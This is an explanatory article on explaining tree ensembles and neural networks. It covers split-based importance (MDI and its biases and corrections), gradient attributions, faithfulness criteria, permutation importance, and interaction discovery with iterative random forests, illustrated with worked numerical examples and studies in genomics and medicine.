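# Explaining tree ensembles by their splits and neural networks by their gradients: what the methods show and where they fail

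## What tree ensembles and neural networks compute, and what an explanation has to match

A predictive model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes a list of input variables, or features (the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence), and returns a number or a class. Tree ensembles and neural networks are two of the most widely used kinds. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees and is a common choice for tables such as loan files or patient records. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic and is the usual choice for images and text. Both predict well but are hard for people to interpret, so researchers have built explanation methods that examine the inside of the trained model. For trees, these methods count or weigh the splits, and for networks, they calculate how the output changes when an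 input changes slightly. Both approaches reduce a long computation to a short list of scores, and it takes some care to define what those scores measure.

### Trees, forests and boosting

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, fit such a tree to data on 270 patients, some with heart disease. The root splits the patients by the result of a thallium stress test, and the nodes below use other measurements. Each comparison cuts the input space at a right angle to one feature's axis, so each leaf corresponds to a box, and all cases in a box get the same output. The tree computes f(x) = Σₘ ŷₘ·1[x ∈ Rₘ], where Rₘ is a box, ŷₘ is its output, and 1[x ∈ Rₘ] is 1 if x is in the box and 0 otherwise.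 The output ŷₘ is the average target value of the training cases in the box or, for classification, their majority class.

The fitting procedure chooses splits one at a time. At each node it searches over features and thresholds and keeps the pair that gives the two child nodes the lowest average impurity, weighted by size. *Impurity* is the spread of the target values in a node, measured by the variance when the target is a number and often by the Gini index when it is a class. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p, the Gini index is 2p(1 − p). In the heart data, 44% of patients have the disease, so the root has an impurity of 2 × 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.49. The thallium test sends the 56% of patients with a normal result to a node where 22% are ill (impurity 0.34) and the rest to a node where 74% are ill (0.38). The weighted average for the children is 0.36, so the split reduces impurity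 by about 0.13. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each node and never revises it, although a worse split might have allowed a much better one further down.

Single trees are unstable, so a new sample of patients can produce quite a different tree. A *random forest* reduces this instability by growing many deep trees, each on a sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and averaging their predictions. If the predictions of B trees each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The forest lowers ρ by restricting each split to a small random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike.

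*Boosting* grows trees, usually shallow ones, in sequence. With squared error, each new tree fits the residuals, which are the errors left by the earlier trees, and a learning rate scales down its contribution. The prediction is the sum of the trees' contributions. In a two-tree example in *TREX* (2020), the first tree returns 5 for one case and the second returns 3.8, so the ensemble predicts 8.8.

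*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) predicts household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, using 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. Its single tree has four leaves, so four sentences describe it completely, and it explains 28% of the variance in income on new data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six splits deep, explains 55%. Each of those trees has up to 64 leaves, and each leaf is a rule, so a full description takes up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 sentences. To work out one prediction, a reader would also have to add the values from 500 leaves, because each case lands in one leaf of every tree. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, graded them A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

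Liu and colleagues also extracted ten rules from the ensemble that together reach 0.50, only a small loss compared with the full ensemble. But the ten rules are a different model, so a bank that decides with the 500 trees cannot use them to explain a refusal unless it also uses them to decide. Summaries of the ensemble itself are therefore still needed.

### A small network and its derivatives

Each unit in a basic neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a ReLU network small enough to run by hand:

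f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

For the input (3, 1), the two inner units return 3 and 1, their combination is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 1. Practical networks differ mainly in size. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each already has 11,301 adjustable parameters, according to Wright and colleagues.

A classification network outputs one raw score per class, called a *logit*. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes logits as unnormalised log-probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. It matters whether an explanation uses logits or probabilities, because equal changes in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. With two classes and both logits at 0, each class has a probability of 50%.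 Raising one logit to 2 increases its class's probability to 88%, and raising it again to 4 increases the probability to 98%.

Training requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. *Backpropagation* computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass, starting at the output and using the chain rule to multiply local derivatives layer by layer. The local derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its input was positive and 0 if its input was negative or, by convention, zero, so an inactive unit passes back 0. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four units received 1, 0, −1 and −10 on the forward pass, and the derivatives arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The units pass back 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, because only the first had a positive input.

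Starting the sweep from a logit instead of the error and continuing it down to the features gives the *input gradient*, which can be drawn as a saliency map when the input is an image. At (3, 1) all the units of f are active and the gradient is (1, −1), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1.

None of this applies to trees. For example, a tree with a single split might return 0.2 for incomes up to 50,000 and 0.7 above. Its derivative is zero at every income except 50,000, where it does not exist because the output jumps. Adding more trees adds more steps but no slopes. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) states that bagged and boosted ensembles are piecewise constant, whatever software builds them. Their gradients are therefore zero almost everywhere, even for the feature that matters most. Merrill, Ward and colleagues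 (2019) faced this problem in lending, where one score may combine boosted trees with a neural network. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, they had to use measure theory to extend a gradient method to both parts. A ReLU network consists of sloped pieces, so its gradient carries information at most inputs, but it has no splits or leaves and its training leaves no record of impurity removed, which is why the two kinds of model have separate explanation methods.

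### Relationships in the data, the function, the computation

An explanation can describe relationships in the data, the function the model computes from inputs to outputs, or the internal steps the model uses to compute that function. A score can be accurate for one of these and wrong for another.

When features are correlated, explaining the data and explaining the model's function give different results. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. The version that preserves the correlations between features gave credit to body mass index, even though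 the model never receives it, while the version that breaks them gave it exactly zero. The credit is wrong as a description of the function but reasonable as a description of the data, since body mass index carries information about the features that the model uses.

Chen and colleagues argue from two experiments that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average value. Their predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. This is as expected, because the other version can give a high rank to a feature that the model ignores, and changing that feature has no effect on the prediction. The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version that respects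 correlations recovered more of the 40. This result gives less support than it seems to for using a model to learn about biology, because the simulated response was a plain sum of the causal genes plus noise, and correlations will not always point to causes so reliably.

The gap between function and computation is easiest to see in a second network from Sundararajan and colleagues:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

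The network g subtracts 1 before the first ReLU, whereas f subtracts it afterwards. When x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference, and when x₁ is below 1, both networks return 0. So f and g agree on every input, but their hidden units can differ. For the input (0.5, 0), the first hidden unit is active in f and inactive in g.

Different arrangements of tree splits can also compute the same function. For example, an ensemble might have two one-split trees, one adding 1 when x₁ is positive and the other adding 1 when x₂ is positive. A single tree can compute the same sum by splitting on x₁ at the root and on x₂ in both branches, with leaves 0, 1, 1 and 2. This doubles the number of splits on x₂ and puts the two features on the same path, though they were in separate trees before. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes how any ensemble can be written as one tree,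 possibly enormous, whose leaves are the non-empty overlaps of the original leaves. Anything inferred from the arrangement of the splits therefore describes that particular arrangement, and applying it to the function requires a further argument.

The computation itself is hard to describe even in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated the possible explanations and found that many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and that a single subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways. Both candidate algorithms they tried passed the standard test, in which the experimenter changes an internal value and checks that the network responds as the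 algorithm predicts.

One current dispute of this kind concerns networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues reported two algorithms. In the "Clock" the network adds angles; in the "Pizza" it averages two points on a circle and finds the slice in which the midpoint lies. As evidence, they showed that the gradients for the two inputs were almost identical in one network (99% similarity) and far apart in another (33%). In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons in the same trained networks and found nearly the same flat disc in both. They conclude that the algorithm is the same. The measured difference in gradients remains, so the dispute is partly about how much two computations that both perform the addition can differ and still count as one algorithm.

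### The terms for judging an explanation

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a bank refused a certain applicant. A *global* explanation concerns the model over a whole population, such as which features weigh most in the bank's decisions. Chen and colleagues compute global scores by averaging the magnitudes of local ones. This common practice discards the sign, so a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half still counts as important.

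An *attribution* is a list of scores, one per feature, for one output. Many methods compute the scores relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. For f at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), one attribution is 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. Here the output is 1, the baseline output is 0, and the scores add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is complete. The plain gradient (1, −1) is not complete, because it adds up to 0.

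*Implementation invariance* means that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions. The gradient has this property, and at (3, 1) it is (1, −1) for both f and g. DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences back through the layers in place of derivatives, does not. Its scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Both pairs of scores are complete, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the lack of invariance as a fundamental weakness, and they are right if the goal is to explain the function. But explaining the computation, including what each hidden unit does, requires a method that can distinguish f from g, which an invariant method cannot do.

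*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the model does, measured by a stated test. One such test deletes the highest-scoring words from a film review and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper imagines a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer.

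Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If reasoning means internal steps, f and g are a counterexample, and a test that relies on this assumption can only check whether an explanation agrees with the function. They argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always fail on some input. They therefore propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task and region of inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. A method could then be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering.

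## Split importance: crediting features with the impurity they remove

*Mean decrease in impurity* (MDI) scores a feature by adding up the impurity removed by splits on that feature in each tree, then averaging the sums over the trees. The fitting procedure already calculates these reductions when it chooses splits, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It works with the variance, the Gini index or any other impurity measure. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), Leo Breiman and his co-authors defined the sum for single trees in 1984, and Breiman proposed the average for forests in 2002. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counts MDI among the most widely used importance measures for forests, and MDI is the default in the Python library scikit-learn.

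For a node t that holds N(t) training cases and has children L and R, a split removes

Δ(t) = I(t) − [N(L)/N(t)]·I(L) − [N(R)/N(t)]·I(R),

where I is the impurity. In a tree T fitted to n cases, the importance of feature k is

MDI(k, T) = Σ [N(t)/n]·Δ(t), with the sum running over the nodes t that split on k.

A feature's importance in a forest is its average importance over the trees. The factor N(t)/n is the share of cases that reach a split, so the root split has a weight of 1 and a split reached by only 1% of the cases has a weight of 0.01. In the heart-disease tree, the thallium test gets about 0.13 for its split at the root, plus smaller amounts if it reappears further down. If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, the scores of all features add up to the impurity at the root, so MDI divides a fixed total among them.

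### Equal roles, unequal credit

Suppose y is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and the four possible inputs are equally likely. One case in four has y = 1, so the variance at the root is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A split on x₁ sends the two cases with x₁ = 0 to a pure node and the other two to a node with one 0 and one 1, where the variance is 0.25. The weighted average variance is now 0.125, so the split removes 0.0625. A split on x₂ then separates the last two cases, which removes all of that node's variance of 0.25. Half of the cases reach the node, so this split's credit is 0.125.

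So x₂ gets twice the credit of x₁, although swapping the two features changes neither the data nor the function. A tree that starts with x₂ computes the same function with the scores reversed, so MDI is not implementation invariant. For exclusive-or, the root split removes no impurity, and the feature below it gets all the credit. In a forest that breaks ties at random, about half of the trees start with each feature, and for the AND function the average scores of both features approach 0.094.

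Averaging helps less when there is no tie. Suppose that x₂ equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%. At the root, x₁ removes 0.09 and x₂ only 0.06, so a tree that searches both features always starts with x₁. In that tree, x₁ scores 0.09 and x₂ scores 0.12, so the feature that is more informative on its own gets the lower score. If each split is limited to one randomly chosen feature, half of the trees start with x₂, and the averages become 0.12 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. This reverses the ranking even though the data and the function are the same.

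MDI therefore describes which feature a greedy search chose, at what point, and how much impurity was left to remove. This history need not match the dependence structure of the data or the final function. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) classifies importance measures by the kind of irrelevance a zero score should indicate, such as no association with the target or no effect on the function. It lists the kind for MDI as "unclear".

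### Features with many distinct values

The search keeps the best threshold it finds, and some features have far more possible thresholds than others. In a node of 200 cases, a continuous feature has 199 possible splits and a binary feature has one. A split on an irrelevant feature usually removes a little impurity by chance, and the largest of 199 chance reductions tends to be larger than a single one. Categorical features with many categories have the same advantage, since there are 511 ways to divide ten categories into two groups.

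Strobl and colleagues documented this bias in 2007, and Li and colleagues later ran an experiment modeled on their main one. The data had 200 cases and five features. One binary feature raised the probability of y = 1 from one third to two thirds. The other four, one continuous and three categorical with 4, 10 and 20 categories, had no relation to y. The MDI of these four irrelevant features grew as the trees got deeper, and it dropped considerably when the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50 cases.

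In *Just Add Noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) prove that when no feature is related to the target, the probability that the root splits on a continuous feature approaches 1 as the sample grows. They also analyse the model Y = X + Z + ε, where X is continuous, Z is −1 or 1, ε is noise, and each has a variance of 1. X and Z contribute equally to Y, but their shares of MDI approach 2/3 and 1/3. The tree splits on Z first, which removes Z's variance of 1. Z is then constant in both children, so only splits on X can remove the remaining variance of 2, which comes from X and the noise.

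This result assumes that the trees grow until every leaf is pure. Such trees use X to reproduce the noise in their training data, so 2/3 accurately describes the fit. It describes the data poorly, because the noise is unrelated to either feature.

The bias is also large in ordinary samples. Li and Melikechi simulated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, and made five of each kind relevant. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forest's MDI reached 0.80 in the simplest setting, and it regularly ranked all 25 continuous features above the binary ones.

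### Credit for fitting noise

A split never increases the weighted impurity on the training data, so irrelevant features get credit when the tree splits on them, and no later step removes it. If the target is random noise and the tree grows until its leaves are pure, MDI divides the target's entire variance among features that predict nothing.

Li and colleagues proved that, for n cases, p features, a maximum depth d and a minimum leaf size m, the expected total MDI of all irrelevant features is at most a constant times d·log(np)/m. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones and of each other. Leaf size affects the bound most. Reducing the minimum from 100 cases to one multiplies the bound by 100, and by more if the trees also grow deeper. Random forests usually have deep trees with small leaves, so they are especially prone to crediting irrelevant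 features.

To test the effect, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with 50 features that had between 2 and 51 distinct values, and drew the five relevant features from the ten with the fewest values. With leaves of a single case, MDI had an AUC of 0.12 for classification, meaning that it ranked a relevant feature below an irrelevant one 88% of the time, much worse than guessing. Both MDI's credit for noise and its preference for features with many values contribute to this result. A second experiment, on measurements of 80 molecules along the fruit fly genome, did not restrict the relevant features to those with few values, and MDI had an AUC of 0.60. Requiring at least 100 cases per leaf raised the AUC to 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.88 in the second.

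Averaging over a forest does not remove the importance that features gain when trees use them to fit noise. When trees fit noise in different ways, their errors partly cancel in the averaged prediction, but impurity reductions are never negative, so they cannot cancel in the averaged importance. A feature can therefore have a high MDI and little effect on the forest's output.

### Copies of a feature

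Raskutti and colleagues give a minimal example of duplicated information. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let x₂ = x₁, and let y = x₁. Splitting on either feature at the root removes all of the variance in y, which is 0.25, so each tree gives 0.25 to the feature it chooses and nothing to the other. In a forest that breaks ties at random, each feature averages about 0.125. Yet neither feature adds information about y once the other is known, so a measure of added information would give both zero.

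Sharing the importance between x₁ and x₂ is easier to defend as a description of the function. Half of the trees use x₁ and half use x₂, so the forest's output depends on both. But the size of each score depends on how many copies the table contains. With ten copies, each would average 0.025, and a variable that determines the target completely could rank below a moderately useful one that appears only once. Adding up the copies' scores restores the 0.25, if the analyst knows which features are copies.

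Raskutti and colleagues ran a simulation with three pairs of nearly identical features, where both members of each pair entered the formula for the target. MDI gave these features high importance. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, which refits the model without a feature and measures how much its predictions worsen, was low for all six because the remaining member of each pair made up for the loss. The results are compatible because MDI credits the splits in a fitted tree, while leave-one-covariate-out importance tests whether a modeller could do without the feature.

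### Measuring on held-out cases

Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases, as Wright and colleagues explain. Because the tree has not seen these *out-of-bag* cases, they can help separate real reductions in impurity from accidental ones. But sending them down the tree and recomputing the impurity at each node does not work, because the recomputation uses their own averages in each child. Splitting any set of cases and taking separate averages almost always reduces the variance, even if the split is arbitrary.

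Li and colleagues found a better procedure by rewriting MDI. As a case moves down a tree, the average target value changes at each split, and each change counts as a contribution from the feature that the split uses. In the AND tree, the average for the input (1, 1) goes from 0.25 to 0.5 after the split on x₁ and to 1 after the split on x₂, so the contributions are 0.25 and 0.5. A feature's MDI equals its contribution times the target, averaged over the training cases. Only (1, 1) has a nonzero target, so averaging over the four cases divides its contributions by four, which gives the same 0.0625 and 0.125 as before.

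Their corrected measure, MDI-oob, takes the contributions from the training data and the targets from the out-of-bag cases. For example, a split on an irrelevant feature might produce two equal groups with averages of 0.4 and 0.6 in the training data, so the contributions are −0.1 and 0.1. These are unrelated to the out-of-bag targets, so the products of contributions and targets cancel on average. Zhou and Hooker's measure uses out-of-bag cases differently and performed about as well. The table gives the AUC for classification from Li and colleagues' experiments.

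| Importance measure | Simulated data, leaf size 1 | Simulated data, leaf size 100 | Genome data, leaf size 1 | Genome data, leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity recomputed out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

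Removing the bias does not guarantee a useful ranking. In the simulated regression task, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, MDI-oob raised the AUC for deep trees from 0.09 to 0.52. Relevant features no longer tended to rank below irrelevant ones, but the ranking was barely better than chance.

### Adding noise to categorical features

Li and Melikechi correct the preference for features with many values by changing the data before the forest is trained. They code each category as a whole number and add a random amount between −0.0001 and 0.0001. All values are then distinct, so a binary feature offers as many thresholds as a continuous one. Rounding still recovers the original category. In the simulation with 50 features, the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.94. Across 51 benchmark datasets, the change left prediction errors essentially the same.

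The method was motivated by forests that gave a low rank to cancer stage, a well-established predictor of survival. In data on 306 patients with bladder cancer and 425 features, nearly all of them continuous measurements of microRNA, the median rank of stage over 50 random seeds was 36 without added noise and 1 with it. Medical knowledge supports a high rank for stage but does not show that it should be first. A more convincing test, with known answers, added a shuffled copy of every feature to a chemistry dataset with 41 features and applied a selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries at 10%. With ordinary MDI, the procedure selected an average of 14.7 of the 41 shuffled copies, all of them continuous. With added noise, it selected none.

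This correction equalises the credit for fitting noise across features but does not remove it. In the model Y = X + Z + ε, both features now approach a share of 1/2, but fully grown trees still distribute a total variance of 3, so each feature gets 1.5, of which 0.5 is noise. The correction also does not separate the credit of correlated features. When each continuous feature had a correlation of about 0.7 with a binary one, the AUC with added noise fell to 0.86, which was still better than the 0.71 for ordinary MDI.

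### MDI as the R² of a regression

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, start from a known equivalence between trees and linear regression. Each split becomes a new column of the data, with a positive value for cases that go left, a negative value for cases that go right, and 0 for cases that never reach the node. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the AND tree has the columns c₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and c₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1). Ordinary least squares then gives

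ŷ = 0.25 − 0.25c₁ − 0.5c₂,

which reproduces the tree's predictions exactly.

The paper proves that a feature's MDI divided by the target's variance equals the R² of a regression that uses only the columns from that feature's splits. R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains. In the example, c₁ alone explains one third of the variance and c₂ alone explains two thirds, which matches the MDIs of 0.0625 and 0.125 divided by the variance of 0.1875. Because this R² is computed on the same cases that determined the splits, overfitting raises it, as it does any training-set R².

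The authors' replacement, MDI+, changes the regression in four ways:

- It adds the original feature to the columns, because a tree can only approximate a straight line by a staircase and needs many splits to do so.
- It penalises large coefficients, which stabilises the fit when columns overlap.
- It predicts each case with coefficients estimated without that case, which reduces the credit for noise.
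- It allows other types of regression and other measures of fit, such as logistic regression for classes or a robust loss for data with outliers.

In simulations by its developers, MDI+ often identified relevant features more than 10% better than its closest competitor. The underlying regression model, RF+, also predicted better than the forest on 23 of 24 regression tasks, though all 24 came from one dataset with 472 samples. The better predictions support using MDI+ to study relationships in the data, as its developers intended. But MDI+ scores describe RF+ rather than the original forest, so if a hospital keeps using the forest, the scores don't explain the model it uses.

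*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to single cases. In a linear model, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value to a prediction. Local MDI+ adds up these products over all columns that belong to a feature, averages over the trees and ranks features by the absolute result. The paper tests the rankings on twelve datasets by keeping the top 10% of features for each training case, replacing the rest with their averages, retraining the forest and measuring its accuracy on unaltered test cases. Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 among four methods, compared with 2.17 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, and 2.83 for TreeSHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The test measures whether a method finds features that predict the outcome, but not whether the original forest relied on them.

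In the experiments, most of the improvement in finding predictive features came from using out-of-bag cases when the test kept 10% of the features, and from adding the original features to the columns when it kept 20%. Adding the original features also accounted for most of the gain in stability across random seeds. In another simulation, six relevant features belonged to a group of 50 correlated ones. Under strong correlation, the three other methods ranked independent noise features above the relevant ones, while Local MDI+ ranked the relevant ones highest even at a correlation of 0.99.

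### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for forests in 2001, shuffles the values of one feature among the out-of-bag cases and measures how much the prediction error grows. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its splits, so two trees that compute the same function receive the same scores, apart from the randomness of the shuffling. For the AND function with equally likely inputs, shuffling x₁ changes the output only if x₂ is 1 and x₁ gets a different value. Each has a probability of one half, so the expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. The same holds for x₂, so a single tree is enough to show that the features have equal roles. The two scores add up to 0.5, which is more than the variance of y, so they are not shares of a total.

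Copies reduce these scores even more than they reduce MDI. If y = x₁ and all trees use x₁, shuffling it gives an expected squared error of 0.5. If half of the trees use an identical copy x₂, shuffling x₁ shifts the forest's output by only half as much, and the squared error falls to 0.125. Shuffling also creates cases with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which never occur in the data. A forest's predictions are unreliable where it had little or no training data, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute the method's instability with correlated features to this problem.

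The method also needs a model that predicts reasonably well. It scored close to 0.5 in all of Li and colleagues' classification tests, and they suggest that the forests were so inaccurate that shuffling even a relevant feature made little difference. On the regression version of the genome data, it scored 0.97 with deep trees, compared with 0.71 for ordinary MDI.

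## Interactions read from features that share a decision path

MDI gives each feature a single score, which cannot show whether two features work together. In the AND function, x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1, but the scores of 0.0625 and 0.125 do not show this. The trees contain more information, because each decision path lists the features that the tree tested on the way to a leaf. Several methods search these lists for features that often appear together and treat them as candidate interactions.

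### Interaction depends on the scale

An *interaction* is a joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two features that are each 0 or 1, it can be measured as

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is zero when each feature adds the same amount whatever the value of the other. For the AND function it is 1.

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output, so a claim that they interact is incomplete without the scale. Suppose the output starts at 1, one feature doubles it and another triples it. The output is then 2 with the first feature, 3 with the second and 6 with both, and the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a log scale, it is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. In a classifier, two features that each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0 do not interact on the logit scale.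 But the probability rises from 50% to 88% with either feature alone and to 98% with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28.

Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. In exclusive-or, raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, and an increasing transformation preserves both directions. If the transformation may also decrease, exclusive-or can be written as a function of the sum x₁ + x₂ that maps 1 to 1 and both 0 and 2 to 0. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, point out that any function of several features can be rewritten in this way if the function applied to the sum may be discontinuous. They conclude that interaction has no clear definition for functions in general, and instead define it within a particular model of the data.

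### What a shared path implies

Two features can interact, on the scale on which the trees are added, only if they share a path in at least one tree. A leaf's box restricts only the features on the path to that leaf, so if x₁ and x₂ never share a path, each leaf depends on at most one of them. The ensemble is then the sum of a part that does not depend on x₁ and a part that does not depend on x₂, so the two features do not interact.

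Sharing a path is not sufficient for two features to interact. The earlier tree with leaves 0, 1, 1 and 2 has both features on every path, yet its output is just their sum. Features also end up on the same path by chance. A path that tests 12 different features contains 66 pairs, and in a deep forest many of the lower splits only fit noise.

The directions of the splits help separate these cases. The AND tree tests x₂ only where x₁ is 1, while the tree for the sum tests it on both sides of the x₁ split. A method can use this difference only if it records which way each path turns, not just which features it tests.

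### Iterative random forests

Checking every set of s features out of p takes on the order of p^s steps, which is impractical for large sets. Basu, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative random forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, avoid this search with a three-stage procedure called iRF.

The procedure first grows several forests in succession. In the first forest, all features have the same chance of being candidates at a split. In each later forest, a feature's chance is proportional to its MDI in the previous forest. Features with a high MDI in early forests therefore tend to appear near the root in later ones, and they divide the data into regions where a feature with little effect of its own can become informative. A feature with an MDI of zero would drop out, but the procedure sets no fixed cut-off for excluding features.

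Next, iRF turns the last forest into a collection of sets. Each training case contributes one set per tree, which contains the features on its path and is labeled with the case's class. The *random intersection trees* algorithm draws sets at random from one class and keeps only the features common to all of them. With the default of five draws, a combination on 90% of the paths survives with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while one on 30% survives with a probability of about 0.002. The algorithm repeats this many times, which avoids listing all possible combinations, and then checks whether the surviving ones are common in one class and rare in the other.

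Finally, iRF draws 10 to 30 new samples from the data with replacement, then grows a forest and runs the search on each. The *stability score* of an interaction is the share of these samples in which the search returns it. A high score shows that the finding does not depend on a few cases, but the effect may still be additive, since two features with strong separate effects could share paths just as reliably. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that iRF does not distinguish additive from non-additive forms.

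They tested the procedure on simulated data with 50 to 2,500 features, where the outcome followed AND, OR and exclusive-or rules and up to 30% of the labels were swapped. In many settings iRF returned the complete rule, of up to eight features, as its most stable interaction, while an ordinary forest rarely yielded interactions of more than two. The two methods predicted about equally well. Behr and colleagues note that the reweighting may carry the bias of MDI in deep trees from one forest to the next, so a feature that gained credit by fitting noise could get more chances to do so.

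The signed version adds the direction of each split. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) describes each leaf by entries such as "x₁ high" and "x₂ low", searches for frequent combinations of these entries, and ranks the combinations by how common, predictive and stable they are.

### Fruit-fly embryos and human hearts

Basu and colleagues applied iRF to enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. For each of 7,809 DNA sequences from early fruit-fly embryos, the features measured how strongly 23 proteins called transcription factors bind to it, along with 13 chemical marks on the material that packages the DNA. The model learned from about half of the sequences and predicted which of the others were active. At the chosen cut-off, 71% of the sequences it labelled active were active.

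Twenty pairs of transcription factors had stability scores above 0.5, and earlier work had reported 80% of them as physical interactions. The proteins Giant and Krüppel formed a pair in every bootstrap sample. These proteins are unusually well studied, so the significance of the 80% depends on how many of the remaining pairs had also been reported. Physical contact also differs from a non-additive effect on the outcome. Basu and colleagues caution that their measurements come from whole embryos and that an interaction in the forest need not be a physical complex.

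The evidence for a three-way interaction between Krüppel, Giant and a protein called Zelda is more direct, although the interaction's stability score was only 0.7. When Krüppel binding was below its median, fewer than 10% of the held-out sequences were active, whatever the levels of the other two proteins. When Krüppel binding was above its median and Giant and Zelda were both high, the share rose to as much as 60%. The choice of scale cannot explain this pattern, because no strictly increasing transformation can turn a flat response into a rising one. The pattern is still an association, and a fourth protein that binds alongside these three could produce it.

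In a second analysis, Basu and colleagues predicted how often human-derived cells include each of 23,823 gene segments in the final transcript. Their method found a combination of six features in half of the bootstrap samples, and two of that combination's five-feature subsets in all of the samples. An exhaustive search would have had to check more than 100 billion combinations of six.

A 2025 study by Wang, Tang and colleagues in *Nature Cardiovascular Research* examined cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart that limits how well it pumps. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) lists the study's method among the signed variants of iRF. Stanford Medicine researcher Euan Ashley worked on the study with the statistician Bin Yu. According to Stanford Medicine (2026), the study established interactions between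 genes as a key driver of the disease, which scientists had long attributed to single mutations.

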